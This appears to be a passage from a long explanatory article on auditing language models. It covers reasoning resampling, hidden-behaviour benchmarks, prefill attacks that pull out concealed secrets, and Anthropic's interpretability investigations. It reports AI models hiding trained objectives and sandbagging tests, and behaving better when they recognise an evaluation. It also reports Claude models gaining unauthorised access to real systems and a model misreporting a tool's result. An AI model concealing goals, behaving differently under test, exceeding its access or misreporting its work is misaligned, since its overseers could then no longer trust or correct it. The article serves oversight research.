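If a model writes out its reasoning, a tester can vary the reasoning instead of the prompt. *Thought Anchors* (2025) measures the importance of each sentence by resampling. The tester cuts the reasoning off just before a sentence, has the model continue many times from there, and records the final answers, then repeats this with the sentence left in place. In an invented example, 80 of 100 continuations reach the right answer after "I should check the first digit again", but only 30 of 100 do when the model writes something different at that point, so keeping the sentence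 raises the rate by 50 percentage points.

Resampling can also distinguish a sentence that sets the direction of the reasoning from one that carries out a calculation the model was going to do anyway. The calculation may be necessary for the answer, but removing it makes little difference if the model writes it again. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and Rajamanoharan, 2025) accounts for this by resampling repeatedly to measure how resilient a sentence is to removal. These experiments don't need internals, but they need an interface that returns the full reasoning and lets the tester continue from an edited version. They also explain only the written reasoning, which may leave out steps the model takes internally.

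A tester who doesn't know what to look for can have another model read many conversations. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this with *AuditBench*, a set of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and had been further trained not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times and made up to ten guesses per run.

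In one condition, the tool Petri turned 106 short instructions into long test conversations with each model, scored them for worrying or bizarre behaviour, and passed the 50 highest-scoring transcripts to the agent. The agent found the hidden behaviour in 30.9 per cent of runs, compared with 35.5 per cent when it could only chat with the model. The transcripts helped it identify models that defer to users who are wrong, raising its successes from 17 to 41 of 64 runs. But for models that put animal welfare first, its successes fell from 60 runs to 37. Petri's standard instructions mostly concern sabotage, and agents that read Petri's summaries followed up the leads in them and asked far fewer questions of their own.

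The most direct method is to ask the model, but its answer may be false. Haiku gave a false account of how it adds, and a model trained to keep a secret will deny having one. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained such models in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. One always gave advice suited to a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. Another followed coded instructions without revealing them, and a third gave hints about a secret word.

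To get past the denials, the researchers asked for the secret and began the model's reply themselves with words such as "My secret is:". The model finished the sentence, and a smaller model guessed the secret from the result. This succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time for the user's gender and the coded instructions. It worked much worse for the secret word, which training had strongly suppressed, though asking for the word in another language helped.

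### Comparing the tools on the same models

Cywiński and colleagues also tried white-box tools, including sparse autoencoders. On direct questions, these helped less than writing the start of the model's answer. A model can refuse to reveal a secret without retrieving it, and then its activations may contain no trace of the secret. In an earlier draft, white-box tools had seemed far more effective at finding the secret word. The training examples had been so narrow that the word left traces throughout the model's activations, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers added unrelated conversations to the training data.

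Black-box tools also outperformed white-box tools in *AuditBench*. The best one had a helper model write many openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, outside its chat format. This raised the agent's success rate from 35.5 to 58.0 per cent. The effect of white-box tools depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the audited model. On the easiest group of models, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. On models trained more strongly against confessing, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

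Results varied widely between models. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder and in 15 with a tool that wrote the start of the model's answers. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. No white-box tool helped the agent find this, but it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs when it had the model write the user's messages, because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic.

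These scores also depend on how well the agent uses its tools. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected outputs. The autoencoder correctly showed features for programming competitions in this model, but agents kept asking generic coding questions.

Neither benchmark included circuit tracing, but *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) did. It uses 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B. Each model is given ten listed properties and makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule that depends on one to four of them. The researchers trained some models to explain their true rule, some to give a false one and some only to decide. GPT-5.1 saw ten decisions and the output of one tool, then guessed the rule. Another model used the guess to predict further decisions. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

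| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanations trained | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |

Asking the model was the best method when its explanations were true, but slightly worse than not asking when they were false. RelP, the gradient-based scoring method that Arora and colleagues use to trace neurons, helped in all three groups. Here it scored how much each property contributed to the decision. RelP needs the weights, so white-box access had some value, but circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

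This result is a fair warning against expecting useful predictions from a language model given a graph, but it is a weak test of circuit tracing as a whole. The transcoders came from Gemma Scope and were trained before these rules existed, so they may have lacked suitable features. GPT-5.1 also could not intervene on the model to test hypotheses drawn from a graph. Zhong and colleagues list better ways of presenting circuit results as future work.

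How researchers plant a fault can also change the ranking of the tools. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that results depended strongly on the training method and that sparse autoencoders gave little valid signal. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the *Pando* models on the same rules with a different method. One white-box tool, which reads a layer's activations as if they were the model's output, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Damage from crude training can therefore make a tool look worse than it is.

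Across the 163 biased medical models that Wang and colleagues audited, the auditor's success with prompts alone depended largely on how often the model's written reasoning stated the bias, with a rank correlation of 0.79. White-box tools helped the auditor find racial bias, but steering the model towards honesty made age bias harder to find.

Methods that work on models that don't hide their aims may fail on models that do. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), a person and an auditing agent examined five models and correctly identified the three saboteurs without flagging the two harmless ones, but the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a different auditing game, by Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

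### When two models give the same answers

Two models can give the same answer on every prompt a tester tries and still compute their answers differently, so behaviour alone cannot prove which mechanism a model uses. This is a common argument for white-box access, but it is weaker than it seems, because different mechanisms usually produce different answers on some prompts, and a tester can look for prompts where they should.

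If the hidden-objective model had learned 47 separate habits, it would behave just like a model that tries to please reward models when tested on those 47 biases. The two explanations predict different behaviour on the other five biases and on biases the tester makes up. For example, a tester could put an invented report in the prompt claiming that reward models favour answers that mention trees, then check whether the model starts mentioning trees. Marks and colleagues' evidence for a general strategy came from behaviour of this kind and did not require the model's activations.

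They did need the idea of reward model biases, and choosing a good test is much easier with the right hypothesis. Random tests are a poor substitute. If two models disagree on a share *p* of prompts, the chance that *n* random prompts all miss the difference is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a disagreement appears on one prompt in a thousand, 1,000 random prompts would miss it about 37 per cent of the time, but one well-chosen prompt could reveal it. An auditor can use internals to form a hypothesis, as with the natural-language readings, and then test it with prompts.

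Internals can also make up for a shortage of observations. When GPT-5.1 saw only three decisions from each *Pando* model instead of ten, RelP's advantage over having no tool was about 10 percentage points in the groups without true explanations, roughly twice as large as before. It shrank as the number of decisions grew. Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any white-box tool can improve predictions:

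gain in best possible accuracy ≤ √(½ · *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

Here *Y* is the model's decision on a new input *X*, *W* is the tool's output, *D* is the set of decisions already seen and *V* is the model's explanation. *I* measures how much information *W* adds about *Y* beyond *X*, *D* and *V*. If *I* is 0.02, the tool can raise prediction accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If the earlier decisions and the explanation determine the new decision, *I* is zero and the tool cannot improve the prediction.

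The limit applies only to predicting what a model will do. Someone may still want to know how the model does it, and different mechanisms can give the same answers across the range that matters. For example, adding by parallel routes and adding by carrying give the same result for every two-digit sum if both work properly. In the hidden-objective model, the general strategy and the direct habit both make "chocolate" more likely. The difference matters to a developer who wants to remove the fault, because training away the strategy could leave the habit in place.

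Prompts are also inadequate when no tester would think of the revealing input, such as a secret phrase that triggers a harmful behaviour. Circuit tracing doesn't readily solve this problem, because the features that respond to the phrase would probably be inactive on an ordinary prompt and so missing from the graph.

A hidden objective is even harder to find in a model that recognises tests. If the model behaves well whenever it detects a test, a better-chosen prompt helps only if the model mistakes it for ordinary use. The model's activations might show that it has detected the test, even when its answer and written reasoning do not.

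## Investigating production models, and the methods laboratories now choose

Outside an auditing game, nobody can tell investigators whether they found the right answer. But a developer whose production model misbehaves has the weights, the activations, the training data and a huge number of transcripts, so its choice of tools is a fair guide to how useful circuit tracing is in practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, describes two investigations that used attribution graphs.

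### A tool that returned the wrong sum

In automated tests, Opus 4.6 had sometimes misreported the output of its tools. In one case, the user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, and the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but Opus 4.6 reported that the tool had returned 491.

The researchers first looked at which features were active and found some related to bugs and deception, which raised the possibility that the model intended to deceive the user. The attribution graph pointed to a more innocent cause. Opus 4.6 had already worked out the sum while reading the problem, where an "ends in 91" feature was active. When it wrote its answer, it attended both to that earlier result and to the tool's output, where an "ends in 92" feature was active, and it gave the earlier result.

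Two other methods helped to establish when the model registered the mismatch. A tool that describes activations in words mentioned deception at the misreported answer but not before it. The researchers also had the model write the user's next message, which produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic concludes that the model did not plan to deceive anyone but afterwards recognised its report as misleading.

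These checks compare one reading of the model with another. A more direct test would be to suppress the "ends in 91" feature and check whether the answer changed to 492. Someone who could only prompt the model could also test part of the explanation, by rigging the tool to return a wrong number on a problem too hard for the model to solve without code. If the model then reported that number, this would support the idea that its own earlier result had displaced the tool's in the original case.

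### An answer learned from a wrong label

The second graph concerns what Anthropic calls "answer thrashing", in which Opus 4.6 alternated between two answers during training. In the published example, it repeatedly calculated that a triangle had an area of 24 square centimetres but kept writing 48. At one point it wrote, "I think a demon has possessed me", and its final answer was 48.

The correct answer was 24, but the label that determined the model's reward was 48. The graph traced the wrong answer back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model processed the problem, before it had calculated anything. As a check, the researchers used the activation-description tool on the activations at one word in the problem, and the output included "the standard answer is 48". Both results are consistent with the model having memorised the wrong answer.

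The transcript alone shows the conflict between the calculation and the answer. Someone without access to the model's internals could change the numbers in the problem and see whether the conflict disappears, as it should if the model memorised one answer. But the best evidence of the error's source is the wrong label, which only someone with access to the training data could find.

Anthropic also found that a feature for panic and anxiety was active in these episodes, but it was also active in many long chains of thought with no expressed distress. Its activity is therefore weak evidence about what caused the thrashing.

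### Why Opus 4.6 answered in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. One message came from a distressed person drinking vodka at three in the morning while their mother slept in the next room. The model replied in Russian, and still did when "vodka" in the message was changed to "champagne".

To find out why, the researchers used a natural language autoencoder, which pairs the natural-language reader from the auditing game with a second model that turns the reader's description back into an activation. The system card calls the tool an activation oracle, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the newer name in their account of the same audit. At the word "next", well before "vodka", the reader's description already mentioned Russian. At "sitting", it described the message as broken English, "likely translated from Russian". A sparse autoencoder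 feature for Russia, which promotes words such as "Moscow", also activated at "next".

The researchers then examined five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. They searched the description of each token for the names of languages. The language of the eventual reply appeared persistently, long before the model wrote anything in it, while other foreign languages hardly appeared.

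The model settled on a language before any plausible clue appeared, so the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. If someone had translated Russian prompts into English but left the responses in Russian, training on these pairs would teach the model to infer a user's "real" language from slight traces in the English. They looked for such examples and found them.

The investigators traced an odd reply to a probable cause without an attribution graph. The malformed data is the strongest evidence, although retraining the model without it would be a more direct test. The descriptions may not have been necessary. When a model answers English in Russian, an obvious step is to search the data for English prompts with foreign responses, which a developer could do without looking at any activations. The descriptions did help explain why the model answered this message in Russian and another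 in Korean. An outsider would not have had the descriptions or the data.

### Turning an activation into words and back

Both parts of a natural language autoencoder start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation vector *h*, taken from one layer at one token, and writes a description *z*. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces a vector *ĥ*. If the description omits something important, *ĥ* will be far from *h*. Training therefore minimises the average of

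‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The reconstructor learns from the descriptions in the ordinary way, by adjusting its weights to reduce the error between *ĥ* and *h*. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, without labels for what the activation means, and receives a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries of ordinary texts, written by another Claude model and paired with the activations at the end of each text. They measured quality as

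share of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The summaries brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The researchers returned to the couplet about the carrot to test whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. In Opus 4.6, as in Haiku, the activation at the line break seemed to contain a plan to end on "rabbit". They edited the description at that token, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, subtracted one vector from the other, and added the scaled difference to the model's residual stream at the line break. When the scaling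 factor was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector might just have promoted that word. A second experiment avoided this problem. For the prompt in which the user asks for an odd number but a formula in the instructions rewards even ones, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, without changing which numbers it mentioned. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers more often, and the increase was larger than with a random vector. This is good evidence that the description captured how the model represented the reward.

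### How a description can mislead

The descriptions often contain false statements, and further training did not make these less common. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage never mentioned. Statements about a text's general theme were more reliable than statements about names or quotations, and statements that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. Removing a true statement usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single statement was true.

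The researchers also checked whether the two parts had developed a private code, in which a harmless phrase carries information that a reader would miss. They shuffled the points in a description, paraphrased it or translated it into French. These changes made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

These tests concern statements about the text, which anyone can check by reading it, but there is no comparable way to check a statement that the model suspects a trick. The verbaliser is a language model, so it could infer a plausible suspicion from the subject of a conversation even if the original model had none. An online critique, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a statement, and that the verbaliser can invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor.

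Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and then testing these with other methods. In their account of the rigged tool, the descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance, and the attribution graph then confirmed it. The system card reverses the order and uses the descriptions to support the graph. The graph also showed the competition between the two numbers, which a description of a single activation doesn't measure.

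### The Jacobian lens

Another recent tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each number in one vector changes with a small change in each number of another. Researchers average Jacobians over many token positions to get one matrix per layer, which they use to translate an activation into a list of tokens.

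Some positions have very noisy gradients, which spoil the average. In the October 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic describes an improved version, the J++ lens, that sorts the activations at each layer into clusters and fits a separate Jacobian to each. It then combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor results. In the researchers' tests, this version better revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

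On the Dallas question, a successful lens readout would include "Texas" at some middle layer. It would not show what activated "Texas" or whether the answer depended on it. An attribution graph suggests answers to both but takes much more work to read, while a lens immediately gives a list of words.

### Incidents that affected real systems

Developers also have to explain behaviour that has already affected other people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

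Anthropic found the incidents mainly by searching text. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

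In a separate incident, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. A transcript shows these actions, but not necessarily whether the model recognised them as transgressive. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicate that it does recognise this at the time. Because the question is about the model's state at a particular moment, a tool that reads states is a more natural choice than one that traces steps.

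### Why two laboratories changed direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) call the new approach pragmatic interpretability in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Researchers choose a problem that matters for safety, find a task that measures progress on it, and try simple methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning. They develop more complicated methods only if the simple ones fail.

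The main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 per cent, apparently because it recognised the tests and chose the most ethical action. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it. The researchers had made the tests useful again, although their understanding of the model was still very incomplete.

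Nanda and colleagues give several reasons for abandoning the more ambitious goal:

- Sparse autoencoders and similar tools still reconstruct activations with a substantial error, and this shows no sign of going away.
- When researchers switch off one component, others can compensate, so the effect of an intervention doesn't cleanly measure what the component was doing.
- The most important behaviours now occur in large models that use tools over many steps and write long chains of thought, where most existing methods struggle.

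The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and regretted measuring progress by reconstruction error and sparsity, which did not measure what the tools could do. When they tried practical tasks, they found that their prediction that classifiers built on sparse features would work better on unfamiliar data was largely false. They still consider autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, including hidden goals and planning.

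Anthropic's team, which developed circuit tracing, described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to concentrate on a long-term plan to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include monitoring models for misaligned behaviour that they don't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research, including work that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

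Lindsey cites the recent security incidents as one reason. Developers need to investigate such incidents and explain them to the public, and the explanation often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

### The case for continuing to trace steps

Both teams see some value in reverse-engineering. Nanda and colleagues call it one bet among several and accept that it might succeed with more time. They ask only that researchers judge it by its results on practical tasks.

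*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that this standard is less neutral than it seems. Research on internals takes more resources than prompting, so if both are judged by the same measure, the projects that survive will be those that improve the score, whether or not anyone understands the model better. The essay concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the measure.

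The rigged tool case is a better argument for tracing because tracing had a practical benefit there. The active features suggested deception, and a monitor that relied on a list of them might have raised a false alarm. The graph gave a different explanation for the same answer. Laboratories that depend on readouts will need some way to settle such cases, and tracing is a promising one, at least where the question concerns a single number or word. Nobody has yet demonstrated a comparable graph for a decision that an agent reached over an hour of work.

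### When the written reasoning becomes less informative

Lindsey also attributes the change to a concern about black-box monitoring. As models become more capable, they may do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning, so reading their text could catch fewer problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than the company's earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's summary does not quantify these changes.

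There are figures for a related problem, which is how often a model mentions that it may be in a test. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 4.6 over three working days. The results, which Anthropic published in the system card, include a comparison with two older models:

| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
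| Correctly picks the evaluation from two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single interaction as an evaluation | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

When the institute asked directly, Opus 4.6 was better than the older models at recognising tests, although it mentioned them less often. Counting mentions alone would have made it seem less aware of tests. Both measurements used only prompts and outputs, so a well-chosen black-box test could still expose the weakness of another. But asking a model to recognise a test doesn't show whether it had recognised the test while taking it.

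Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this unspoken recognition in the activations. In one test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who was going to shut it down was having an affair. It did not blackmail the engineer, and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The researchers could not compare these descriptions with the model's actual belief, so they checked whether their measure of recognition changed when it should. It fell when they made the scenarios more realistic, and it was low in ordinary use. Of 50 internal coding transcripts, only two had activation descriptions that mentioned an evaluation, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

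Anthropic now includes readings of model internals in its audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge model scores how far awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. The share of transcripts scoring at least 6 out of 10 was 32 per cent for Opus 5, 35 for Mythos 5.1, 36 for Opus 5.5 and 43 for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how the awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The percentage does not distinguish a model that behaves better in tests from one that merely works more carefully in them, although the first is a more serious problem.

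Outside testers have less to work with. Apollo Research received one early version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic published the system card in early February. Apollo found no flagrant misalignment, but it declined to give a formal assessment because the model wrote so often that it might be in a test. Apollo knew its results were unreliable because the model wrote down its suspicion. If a model recognises a test without writing this down, testers who see only its text could easily accept its good behaviour as genuine.
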